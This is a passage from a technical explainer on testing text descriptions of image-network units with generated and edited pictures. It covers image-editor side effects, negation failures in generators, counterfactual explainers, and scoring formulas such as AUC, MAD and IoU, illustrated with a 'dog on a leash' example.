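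e(none) + s_I × [e(I) − e(none)] + s_T × [e(I, T) − e(I)]

The first bracket is what the original image adds, and the second is what the instruction adds once the model has the image. Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the original, while raising s_T makes the edit stronger. If s_T is too low, the leash stays on the dog, but if s_T is high and s_I is low, the edit removes the leash and may change the street as well. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5, and they adjusted both for each picture. A tester who also adjusts them for each picture should choose which edited version to use before reading the unit's activation, because otherwise that choice can determine the result.

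The model also learned associations from its generated training data. When Brooks and colleagues asked it to make people look like doctors or flight attendants, the results reflected correlations between profession and gender. When it added a boat, it also added ripples in the water. The ripples make the picture more believable, but a unit that responded to the new picture might be responding to the ripples rather than the boat.

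### Inpainting and newer editors

Inpainting confines an edit to the area under a mask. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, describe the usual way to remove an object. A detector finds the object named in the instruction, a second model traces its outline, and an inpainting model fills the masked area with matching background. To replace the object, the user names the new one in the inpainting prompt. Adding an object is harder to automate because there is no object to outline yet. Builders of training data mostly avoid this problem by removing an object from a picture, then using the edited picture as the "before" and the original as the "after".

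If the software copies everything outside the mask from the original, those pixels cannot change. An instruction alone doesn't guarantee this. But the mask can be hard to place. To remove a leash that runs across a dog's chest, for example, the model has to redraw some fur, and if the leash's shadow and the hand holding it are outside the mask, they stay in the picture.

Image editors have grown much larger since 2022. *InEdit-Bench* (2026) traces their development from InstructPix2Pix through MagicBrush, which added human-annotated pairs, and MGIE, which uses a multimodal language model to interpret the instruction, to general models such as OmniGen and Gemini. *EditJev* (2026) lists Qwen-Image-Edit at 20 billion parameters and HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct at 80 billion. Models of this size are slow and expensive to run, so the paper proposes sending easy requests to smaller ones. That would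 suit a tester who needs several hundred edits, most of them as simple as removing a leash. *VibeEdit* (2026) cites even newer editors, including Qwen-Image-2.0 and FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0.

### What a pair holds constant

Two separately generated pictures, one of a leashed dog and one of a loose dog, show different dogs in different streets, even if the prompts name the same breed and place. In a good before-and-after pair, the dog, its pose, the street, the light and the camera angle are all the same. Let xᵢ be a photograph with the leash and xᵢ′ its edited copy without it. The paired difference in activation is

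dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)

and the tester averages it over n photographs. If the unit returns 5.0 for a photograph and 1.2 for the copy, the difference is 3.8.

Pairing each image with an edited copy makes the estimate far more precise when activations vary a lot from scene to scene. Suppose the leash adds the same amount to the activation in every scene, differences between scenes have a standard deviation of 1.5, and other independent variation has a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two unrelated pictures then has a variance of 2 × (1.5² + 0.3²) = 4.68. In an edited pair, the scene's contribution cancels out, which leaves a variance of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Ten edited pairs would therefore estimate the leash's effect as precisely as 260 pairs of unrelated pictures.

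The exemplars are the images with the highest activations, so almost any edit may lower the activation. The tester therefore needs a control edit, such as removing a litter bin, to tell whether a positive difference is due to the leash.

### Searching for the change

So far the tester has started from a description and made an image to match. A visual counterfactual explainer starts from the model's output. It searches for a small, realistic change to an image that alters the output, and leaves a person to say what changed. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search for a classifier as

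minimise d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, d the distance between them and M the set of realistic images. The function f is positive as long as the classifier's answer stays the same. For a unit, the first condition would require the activation to drop below the firing threshold.

Without M, the search tends to find adversarial examples, which flip the output through changes too faint for a person to see. An image generator keeps the search among realistic pictures, though some of the changes it finds are still misleading. The paper also argues that the smallest change isn't always the most useful. If a face is halfway between smiling and serious, a clear change to the mouth explains more than a faint change to scattered pixels. Its method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), therefore favours changes to a few features. After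 finding one change, it blocks that change and looks for another.

DiG-IN was an early method of this kind for single neurons. It runs Stable Diffusion without any randomness after the starting noise, so the picture depends only on that noise and the encoded text. Augustin and colleagues calculated how small changes to the noise and the text would affect a neuron's activation, adjusted both to move the activation in the desired direction, and repeated this about 20 times. To edit a real photograph, they first found settings that reproduced it, and penalised changes to the main object.

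One neuron that earlier researchers had marked as responding to the background affected whether a classifier identified a fiddler crab in a photograph. Raising the neuron's activation made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence that the photograph showed a fiddler crab changed greatly, even though the crab itself hardly changed. For "prairie chicken", the amount of dry grass changed instead.

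The main attraction of the method is that it finds features the tester might never have thought of, such as sand when the pool of descriptions is about crabs. But "sand" is itself a description inferred from a few pictures, and "beach", "pale brown" and "fine grain" would fit them too. The altered picture can't test "sand", because the search chose it for its effect on the neuron. The tester has to add these descriptions to the pool and make new probes, such as a gravel beach or a heap of brown sugar.

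Augustin and colleagues also searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, much as a discriminating probe separates two descriptions. One search showed that a CLIP classifier labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge". CLIP made the same error on real photographs, giving that label to 14% of the test images of viaducts.

DiG-IN needs access to the network's internals, and it can only find features that its generator can draw. In one failed case, Stable Diffusion did not recognize "Clumber" as a dog breed and drew a person instead. DiG-IN also shows only one feature per neuron, so it could show that a neuron responds to leashes but miss that it also responds to trumpets.

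### Counterexamples for Clever Hans classifiers

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people who questioned him. Researchers use his name for classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong feature. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used counterfactual images to find and correct such classifiers.

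One of their datasets contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier has to tell "primordial" from "growing" follicles by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The images fall into a two-by-two table with very uneven cells:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Primordial** | 776 | 155 |
| **Growing** | 117 | 459 |

A rule based only on size would get 1,235 of these right, or 82%. To expose this, Bender and colleagues averaged the accuracies for the four cells, which would give the size rule 50%.

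Their method takes a training image and uses SCE to find a change that flips the classifier's prediction. A "teacher" then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If SCE has only enlarged a primordial follicle and the classifier now predicts "growing", the image is a counterexample to the idea that the classifier uses cell layers. The method adds the image to the training data with the label "primordial" and retrains the classifier. The table shows the average accuracy over the four cells, in per cent.

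| True feature and misleading feature | Before | After | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, brightness of the background | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Smile, copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Cancer cells, hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Cell layers, follicle size | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

Several of the competing methods also received labels that identified the misleading feature in each image, which gave them an advantage over the new method. But the new method had a large advantage of its own, because in most of the experiments the teacher was a second classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation. Anyone who had such data could train on it directly. Human teachers took part only in a test on the squares, where they also improved the classifier. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier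 did no better than guessing, so the extra images were useless without correct judgments about what had changed.

The choice of explainer mattered as much. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with an older method called ACE, accuracy on the squares and the cancer images didn't improve. So when a search finds no misleading feature, the search method may be the reason.

SCE is also slow, taking roughly 50 seconds per image. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid the repeated search. They break CLIP's numerical summary of an image into components, change one component, and use a generator to draw the result. On the blond-hair task, their method produced about 12 images a second. Only 42% of these changed the classifier's answer through a real change in content, compared with 92% for SCE, but the method still produces far more usable images per hour.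 A component found without labels may not match any word, so someone still has to look at the images and name it.

### When to generate and when to edit

Editing suits changes to small details and surroundings. To find out whether the unit depends on the leash or the pavement, the tester can remove the leash or replace the pavement in the fifteen exemplars, then compare the unit's response to each original and its edited version. This tests only those fifteen scenes, which may all be city streets in daylight. Generated images are better for checking whether the result also holds in other settings, such as beaches and kitchens.

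Some cells of the two-by-two are hard to fill by editing. Removing the dog from a photograph may leave a taut leash attached to nothing, so it is easier to generate an image of the leash on its hook. Generation is also simpler when the test needs a new camera angle or a different number of dogs. InstructPix2Pix couldn't change the viewpoint and handled counting poorly, and Zang and colleagues still classify both as advanced editing tasks.

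Testing a disjunction such as "dog on a leash, or trumpet" requires showing the trumpet in a scene that does not already activate the unit, either by generating a new picture or by adding a trumpet to a picture of an empty street. Adding a trumpet to a photograph of a leashed dog would not show whether the unit responds to trumpets, because the unit already fires for that photograph.

The most important probe is worth making by both generation and editing. If the unit does not fire when the tester edits out the leash, but fires for generated pictures of loose dogs, it may respond to loose dogs only in some settings, or the editor may have damaged the dog's neck along with the leash. The tester should look closely at the pictures before changing the description.

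## Checking that the image is a fair test

A generated or edited image can be an unfair test of whether a network responds to leashes for three reasons. It may not match the prompt, as when the prompt asks for a leash on a hook and the generator adds a dog underneath. It may show the right thing but include another change, as when an editor removes the leash and also smooths the dog's fur. Or it may look faultless but produce a different activation from a photograph of the same scene, because the network responds to traces left by the generator.

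The cheapest check is to inspect the picture. After that come control edits, a second generator and, where they exist, matching photographs.

### Generators fall back on the usual pairing

Generators often get the most useful test images wrong. For example, a researcher may want an image of a leash without a dog because photographs nearly always show the two together. But generators learn from photographs, so they may add the dog anyway. The resulting image can't help the researcher choose between rival descriptions, because all of them predict that the unit fires for a leashed dog.

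This error can favour a simpler description over the correct one. Suppose the unit detects dogs on leashes. If the prompt for a loose dog produces an image that includes a leash, the unit fires, and the result wrongly supports the description "dog". The result would wrongly support "leash" if the prompt for a leash alone also produced a dog.

Several groups have measured how often image generators ignore negation. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares images generated from paired prompts such as "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road". All three open models tested at full scale drew the ambulance both times. Human raters judged 300 pairs from each of two of these models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and saw the unwanted object, attribute or relation in 87.3% of the images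 from negated prompts. The raters did not agree closely, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Two closed models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, scored about 0.09 on an automatic measure of how well they followed the prompt, where 1 is perfect. The best open model scored 0.038. The software is stricter than the human raters, who counted 6.2% of pairs as clean successes when it counted 0.5%. FLUX.2 scored higher when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean" (0.058), than when it used "no" or "not" (0.027). This supports describing a bare neck instead of asking for no leash.

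*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) counted a negated prompt as satisfied only if the image included the named object, so a model couldn't pass "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Across eleven generators, accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Picking the cup's colour at random from the benchmark's ten would satisfy the second prompt nine times in ten, so naming the colour made the results worse. Accuracy was similar for "near" (45.8%) and "far from" (43.2%).

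Image models handle unusual combinations better than negation when the prompt only names two things. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) matched 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together with common pairs. Ten open models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. The drop was much larger when prompts changed a law of nature and described the visible result. The same models fell from 0.74–0.88 on ordinary prompts to 0.29–0.44 on these, and four closed models fell from 0.91–0.95 to 0.63–0.67. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives "a shrimp made of steel" as a prompt for which the output is still biased towards the common concept.

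Replacing the name of the target object or attribute with a description helped every open model a little. FLUX.2-dev improved the most, from 0.42 to 0.51. A tester could try "a long strap with a metal clip, hanging from a hook", which avoids the word that makes the generator add the dog, though the generator might draw a belt instead.

The newest models still fail on deliberately difficult prompts. One prompt in Hu, Bell and Zheng's *GenOlympiad* (2026) asks for a football team celebrating because it has the lowest score. On prompts like this, which contradict common sense, the best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 27.8% of cases, and GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 23.0%. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's success rate rose to 33.0%. A leash on a hook is far easier to draw than these scenes, so the figures don't predict how often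 a model will get it wrong. A tester who uses a rewriter also has to check what it adds, because it may put a kennel in one picture and not the other.

The image must also give each attribute to the right object. *SANEval* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of current generators when a scene holds several objects. Generators also become less reliable as prompts add requirements. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, FLUX.2-dev satisfied 76.3% of prompts that made one positive statement and 50.1% of those that made two. With two positive and two negated statements, no model exceeded 8.4%. "A terrier with a red collar and no leash, beside a blue bicycle that is not in front of it" is therefore a poor prompt, however well the image it describes would separate the rival descriptions.

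### What a faulty picture does to the odds

Suppose that "dog on a leash" and "leash" are equally likely, and that the prompt for a leash and no dog produces a dog anyway 20% of the time. Every picture shows a leash, so "leash" predicts that the unit always fires. "Dog on a leash" predicts that it fires only for the 20% with a dog. If the unit fires,

P("leash" | fires) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

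With a generator that never failed, the result would have been 1.

If a checker accepts every correct picture and 10% of the faulty ones, then out of 100 pictures it accepts the 80 correct ones and 2 of the 20 with a dog, so 2.4% of the accepted pictures are faulty. If the unit fires for an accepted picture, the probability of "leash" rises to 1/1.024, or 0.98. The checker raises the expected information gain from 0.61 bits to 0.92.

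The checker can't make up for a very bad prompt. Human ratings of negated prompts suggest that 87% of the pictures could contain a dog. In that case, an unchecked response would move "leash" only from 0.50 to 0.53. With the same checker, about four in ten accepted pictures would still contain a dog, and "leash" would reach only 0.71. The tester should reword the prompt before relying on the checker.

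If the unit doesn't activate, the description "leash" fails even if the picture accidentally includes a dog, because a unit that detects leashes would have activated anyway. This holds only if the leash is visible. If it was drawn as a shadow or is hidden behind a coat, the lack of activation is not evidence against "leash". The tester should check every picture for both the dog and the leash before reading the activation. Anyone who checks only the pictures with surprising results will discard faulty pictures that contradict the favoured description and keep faulty ones that agree with it.

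Making more pictures helps if their faults are independent. Three unchecked pictures that all make the unit fire would then raise the probability of "leash" to 0.99. But the 20% may be the chance that a particular wording puts a dog in every picture. Then either all three pictures would have the fault or none would, and the probability would stay at 0.83. It is safer to vary the wording as well as the random seed.

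### Inspecting without knowing the hypothesis

A person or a vision-language model can inspect the image, but neither should be told which description the tester favours or how the unit responded. In the negation study by Gautam and colleagues, raters saw only a picture and a phrase such as "lit lamp", not the prompt.

The form of the questions strongly affects how well a model judge agrees with people. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight model judges with people on 600 generated pictures, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 48.2 when it answered one question about the whole prompt and 74.3 when it answered a separate question about each object and statement. Asking about negated statements in negated form ("is the bench non-wooden?") lowered its score from 74.3 to 66.5 and another judge's by 18.8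 points. The inspector should therefore answer "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a leash?" instead of "Does this show a leash without a dog?"

With separate questions, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 82.0% of the pictures that people accepted, and people agreed with 84.1% of its acceptances. Together with the kappa of 74.3, these figures imply that about a third of the pictures were correct and that the judge accepted roughly 8% of the faulty ones. The 10% in the worked example is therefore realistic for simple questions about colour, material and position.

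Hu and colleagues split harder questions into steps. To count blue caps, their software draws a box around each one, and a vision-language model checks that every box holds a blue cap before a program counts the boxes. If the boxes still fail this check after several tries, the software gives no score. A tester could look for a small dog at the far end of a street in the same way, and discard any picture whose boxes keep failing the check.

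Models that inspect pictures tend to be least reliable on counterexample images. *CounterCount* (2026) asked 16 vision-language models to count parts of familiar subjects. They were right for 91.6% of ordinary pictures but only 49.5% of altered ones, where most errors came from giving the usual count. People stayed close to perfect. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models saw an animal beside a copy with one extra leg and had to say whether the two had the same number of legs. They correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lei and colleagues also found weaker agreement between people and model judges on counterfactual pictures (kappa of 0.58 to 0.70) than overall (0.71 and 0.76).

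A generator and an inspector may therefore make the same mistake for the same reason. An editor asked to remove a leash may leave a thin line of it on the dog's chest, and an inspector that relies on how dogs usually look may miss it. If the inspector accepted half of the faulty pictures in the worked example instead of a tenth, "leash" would reach 0.90 instead of 0.98. A person should check a sample of the accepted pictures to estimate this rate, or check all of them if there are few, as Bongard-RWR+ did with the generated images for its visual puzzles.

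### Side effects of edits and how to control for them

Image editing models often make small changes across a picture that inspection can miss. *PaintBench* (2026) divided the number of pixels that editing models changed by the number that the instruction called for. Depending on the model, the median ratio was between 1 and 8 for the largest regions and between 50 and 1,400 for regions smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A leash 300 pixels long and 5 wide covers 1,500 pixels, about 1.5 times the area of a 32-by-32 region, so removing one is likely to change many times more pixels than necessary.

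Newer editors aren't clearly better at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. In a test of local edits in *SR-Edit* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 got a higher overall rating than InstructPix2Pix (3.84 against 2.69), but its images were less similar to the originals (0.61 against 0.67, where 1 means identical). The difference in similarity may partly reflect how much each editor changed, since a picture that is barely edited stays similar to the original.

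The unwanted changes can be quite specific. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that made a person prettier and another result in which an elephant had moved. The checklist in *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) covers changes inside the edited object, such as a new shape when the instruction asked only for a new colour, as well as changes elsewhere. For the leash, an inspector would look for:

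- a different pose, breed or coat
- extra or missing people, animals and limbs
- new lighting, seams or blur in the background
- lost detail in the fur and paving stones

Software can measure part of this. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a segmentation model to mark the object that should change, then averages the pixel differences outside that area. This measure depends on a good mask and exact alignment between the images. If the whole street shifts by one pixel, the average rises even though nothing of interest has changed. The average can also stay low when the edit adds a tag to the dog's collar.

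Two extra versions of the photograph show whether the side effects matter to the unit, which these measurements cannot show. The first is a reconstruction without change, made by running the photograph through the editor without requesting an edit. Many editors compress a picture into a smaller numerical code and expand it again, which can soften fine texture even when the content stays the same. The second is a control edit, which removes something irrelevant. Editors make the most unintended changes when the target is small, so the thing removed should be about as small and thin as the leash and close to the dog. A crack in the pavement is better than a litter bin across the street. Suppose the activations are as follows.

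| Version of the photograph | Activation | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | |
| Reconstruction without change | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Crack in the pavement removed | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Leash removed | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Editing in general lowers the activation by about 0.5, of which 0.2 comes just from passing the image through the editor. The remaining drop of 3.3 is due to the leash. If removing the crack had lowered the activation by 3.5, the experiment would have shown almost nothing about leashes.

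A single control can mislead, since the unit may happen to respond to cracks, so two or three are better. The tester can also ask the editor to put a leash back into the edited copy. If the activation returns to about 5, damage to the fur probably didn't cause the drop.

### Do networks respond differently to generated pictures?

Even when generated pictures pass every check so far, a network may still respond less to them than to photographs. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) looked for this difference in an InceptionV3 scene classifier, using photographs from the SUN2012 collection. They recorded the responses of the 64 units in its last dense layer, where each unit draws on the whole picture.

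For each of 793 photographs, they made two counterparts. They generated one from a text prompt that named the scene and listed the objects annotated in the photograph. For the other, the generator added a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and redrew it using the same list of objects, which is close to reconstructing it unchanged. They also compressed and blurred the photographs to see whether ordinary loss of quality would have the same effect.

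The table gives the number of units whose average activation fell. The last column shows how often the original gave the higher activation, counting only units whose label matched an object in the photograph.

| Compared with the original photograph | Units with a lower average (of 64) | Original higher, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 12 | 48% |
| Mild blur | 22 | 51% |
| Medium blur | 37 | 57% |
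| New picture from the object list | 42 | 66% |
| Photograph redrawn by the generator | 53 | 74% |

The generated pictures lowered activations more than compression or blur did. But the middle column includes any fall, however slight, and about 32 of the 64 units would show one by chance if generation had no systematic effect. Of the counts in that column, only 53 is far from 32.

The most dramatic result needs more careful interpretation. Sen Sarma and colleagues took the units that a photograph activated to at least 80% of their maximum and counted how many still reached that level for the counterpart. Only 7% did for the new pictures and 20% for the redrawn ones. But these units were chosen near their peak, so almost any change to the image will lower their activation. Even after JPEG compression, which most people would hardly notice, only 60% of the units still reached the 80% level.

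The larger problem is that they report no check that the generated pictures contained the listed objects. If a prompt lists twelve objects and the generator draws nine, the units for the other three will stay inactive simply because those objects are missing. This is a less likely explanation for inactive units in the redrawn pictures, which keep the layout of the photograph. But some of the redrawn pictures were visibly distorted, especially when the photograph was low-resolution.

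A repeat with other photographs (ADE20K) and another network (ResNet50V2) suggests that these faults account for much of the difference. For units that matched an object, photographs redrawn by Stable Diffusion gave a lower activation than the originals in 54% of comparisons, and completely new pictures did so in 72%. With the newer generator FLUX.1, the figures were 57% and 69%. Average activation with FLUX.1 was lower for 31 units with redrawn photographs and 34 with new pictures, about what chance would give, although it fell for most of the 20 units with well-confirmed labels (14 and 15). Generation itself therefore probably lowers activation somewhat, at least in the last layer of these two classifiers, but the size of the effect varies a good deal with the generator and the network.

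Even a modest loss of response to generated images makes a unit's failure to respond weaker evidence against a description. Suppose a unit that detects leashes doesn't respond to 15% of well-drawn ones. After one failure to respond, the probability of "leash" would then be 0.13 instead of 0. To account for this loss, the tester should compare generated images with other generated images. If the unit's response averages 3.5 for generated leashed dogs and 5.0 for photographed ones, the tester should compare its response to the generated leash on a hook with 3.5.

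### A second generator and matching photographs

Repeating the test with a second generator shows whether the response depends on one model's quirks, such as how it draws fur or a tendency towards warm light. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with LINE. It helps if the second generator has different weaknesses. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, FLUX.2-dev was the best of the eleven generators on single positive statements, while Janus-Pro-7B was the best on single negated ones (54.8%, against 42.6% for FLUX.2-dev). Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both may have been trained on photographs in which leashes appear with dogs. The second set of pictures needs the same inspection as the first.

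Testing with real photographs avoids the generator. A collection may hold only a few photographs of leashes without dogs, but even five are worth testing, and a tester can hang a leash on a hook and take twenty more in a few minutes. The photographs should resemble the generated pictures in how large the leash appears and how cluttered the room is. Otherwise, a difference in activation could have several causes.

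Some probes show things that cannot be photographed, such as the horse with antelope horns that Rott Shaham and colleagues made. The tester can then measure the gap between generated and real pictures on subjects that can be photographed, here ordinary horses and antelopes, and assume that the gap is about the same for the horned horse. That assumption is least safe for strange pictures, because generators draw those worst.

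## Scoring the responses

Once the test images have passed inspection, the researcher runs the network on them and records the unit's activation for each one. An activation of 3.5 means little by itself, so the researcher has to compare it with the unit's activations for other images. The choice of comparison images and scoring formula determines which mistakes in a description the researcher can detect.

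### Generated images against ordinary photographs

*CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, scores a finished description in three steps. First, a text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, 50 in most of the paper's experiments. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually held-out images from the dataset it was trained on. Finally, two formulas compare the network's activations on the two sets.

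Let a₁ to aₙ be the activations for the control photographs and b₁ to bₘ those for the generated pictures. The area under the curve, or AUC, is

AUC = [number of pairs with b > a + ½ × number of pairs with b = a] / (n × m)

This is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph does, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. (*CoSy* prints a version that gives ties no credit, but the half is standard.) The mean activation difference, or MAD, is

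MAD = (mean of the b's − mean of the a's) / standard deviation of the a's

AUC uses only the order of the activations, so one extremely high value barely affects it. MAD also reflects how much higher the activations are.

The paper checked the procedure on 50 output-layer units from each of four image classifiers. The correct description of these units is known because each one stands for a single class. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the classifier, and random class names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The units also responded slightly more to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, whereas Sen Sarma and colleagues mostly found weaker responses to generated scenes. The difference may be due to the prompt, which specified a close-up of the object.

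*CoSy* then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks.

| Method | How it finds a description | Average AUC, lowest and highest network |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | Picks the dataset label with the highest AUC | 0.73–0.96 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Uses CLIP to match the unit's activations to a list of words | 0.78–0.95 |
| MILAN | Writes a phrase for the top images | 0.44–0.65 |

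INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by the same formula. MILAN produces phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so its low scores don't prove that its descriptions are wrong. Scores were also lower in the early layers of a network, where units detect simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

### How the benchmark has fared

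Other researchers soon adopted the procedure. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applied it to language models, using ten generated texts per description instead of images and random texts as controls. Zaigrajew and colleagues used it as the main benchmark for LINE, which averaged an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT.

AUC often reaches its maximum, after which it can't rank good descriptions, so LINE guides its search with the plain average activation instead. AUC also depends on the image generator. LINE and the benchmark both used Stable Diffusion XL, and when LINE switched to FLUX, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. On a second test that used no generated images, the Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX versions of LINE did about equally well.

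For the second test, Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each photograph in a dataset matched the description. They correlated these ratings with the unit's activations, and LINE's average correlation was only 0.047. Some of the gap between that and an AUC of 0.95 probably comes from SigLIP's ratings being rough. AUC also measures whether typical examples of the description activate the unit more than other images do, while the correlation measures how well the description accounts for the activations across all the photographs.

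The two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. On all four ResNet networks in the comparison, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) on AUC but lower on correlation. DnD captions cropped parts of a unit's top images, and Zaigrajew and colleagues say its descriptions tend to be too broad, such as "various perched creatures". AUC penalises broad descriptions but not narrow ones, which could explain the reversal.

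### Recall, precision and overlap

Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 scoring formulas in one framework. Each formula takes two lists with an entry for every test image. One list holds the unit's activations, and the other records whether the description fits the image. Three simple formulas are:

- **Recall:** of the images that make the unit fire, the share that fit the description
- **Precision:** of the images that fit the description, the share that make the unit fire
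- **Intersection over union (IoU):** Network Dissection's ratio (both divided by either), here counting images instead of areas

Consider again the unit that fires only for pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

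Recall is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU is the only score that is higher for "pet" than for all the others. Researchers who show raters a unit's top images measure recall. Those who generate images from a description measure something close to precision, because every such image is a positive test.

The paper turns this example into two tests of the formulas. Both start from a unit and its correct description. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that fit the description, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to other images at random until twice as many have it, as if the description were too broad. A sound formula should return a lower score in both cases.

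Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their descriptions perfectly. They counted how often the score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula passed if its score dropped this far in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table gives the results for real units.

| Formula | Score dropped, missing labels | Score dropped, extra labels | Verdict |
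|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC, as in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |

Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and it ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under a graph of precision against recall. Of the other nine formulas, seven failed and two gave mixed results. One of the seven reverses *CoSy*'s AUC, which the paper calls "AUC". This reversed version measures whether images that make the unit fire fit the description better than other images do, and it fails the extra-labels test instead.

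AUC and MAD fail because most units fire rarely. Suppose a unit returns 1 for a share γ of all images and 0 for the rest. Taking the label away from half of the images that fit moves them into the comparison group, where they tie with the images that kept it. AUC then drops from 1 by

γ / [2(2 − γ)]

This is 0.026 if the unit fires for 10% of images, 0.0025 for 1% and 0.00025 for 0.1%. A high AUC is still evidence that images fitting the description activate the unit, but for a rare feature it is almost no evidence of whether other images activate it too.

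### The pet detector, scored with generated images

Suppose the unit returns 1 for every pet and 0 for everything else, and 1% of the control photographs show pets. All the pictures generated from "pet" return 1. They beat 99% of the control photographs and tie with the remaining 1%, so

AUC = 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.995

The pictures generated from "dog" also return 1, since dogs are pets, and get the same 0.995. If half of the pictures generated from "animal" show pets, that half scores 0.995. The other half ties with 99% of the control photographs and loses to the rest, which gives 0.495. The average is 0.745.

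The control activations have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0995, so MAD is 9.9 for "pet" and "dog" and 4.9 for "animal". With both formulas, "animal", which is too broad, scores lower than "pet", but "dog", which is too narrow, scores the same as "pet".

The tester needs images that fit "pet" but not "dog". Suppose the new test set contains 50 generated images of dogs, 50 of cats, 50 of wild animals and 50 of empty rooms, and the tester works out which of the 200 images each description fits.

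| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Now even AUC separates "dog" from "pet", because a third of the images that "dog" excludes make the unit fire. Adding cat images helped more than changing the formula would have. But the exact scores depend on the mix of images. With 150 cats instead of 50, the IoU for "dog" would be 0.25. The table shows which description is best, but it doesn't estimate how well each would do on ordinary photographs.

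The repair also requires labelling each image by what it shows. *CoSy* labels images by where they came from, so a control photograph of a dog counts as a non-dog because it wasn't generated from the word "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that AUC and MAD suit such incomplete labels, since missing labels hardly change their scores. For the same reason, AUC and MAD don't reveal when a description is too narrow.

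As another remedy, they suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two as F1. Huang and colleagues did this for text. If 60% of the pet photographs show dogs, "dog" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. The F1 is 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". The photographs for recall should be a random sample of those that make the unit fire, not only the top fifteen.

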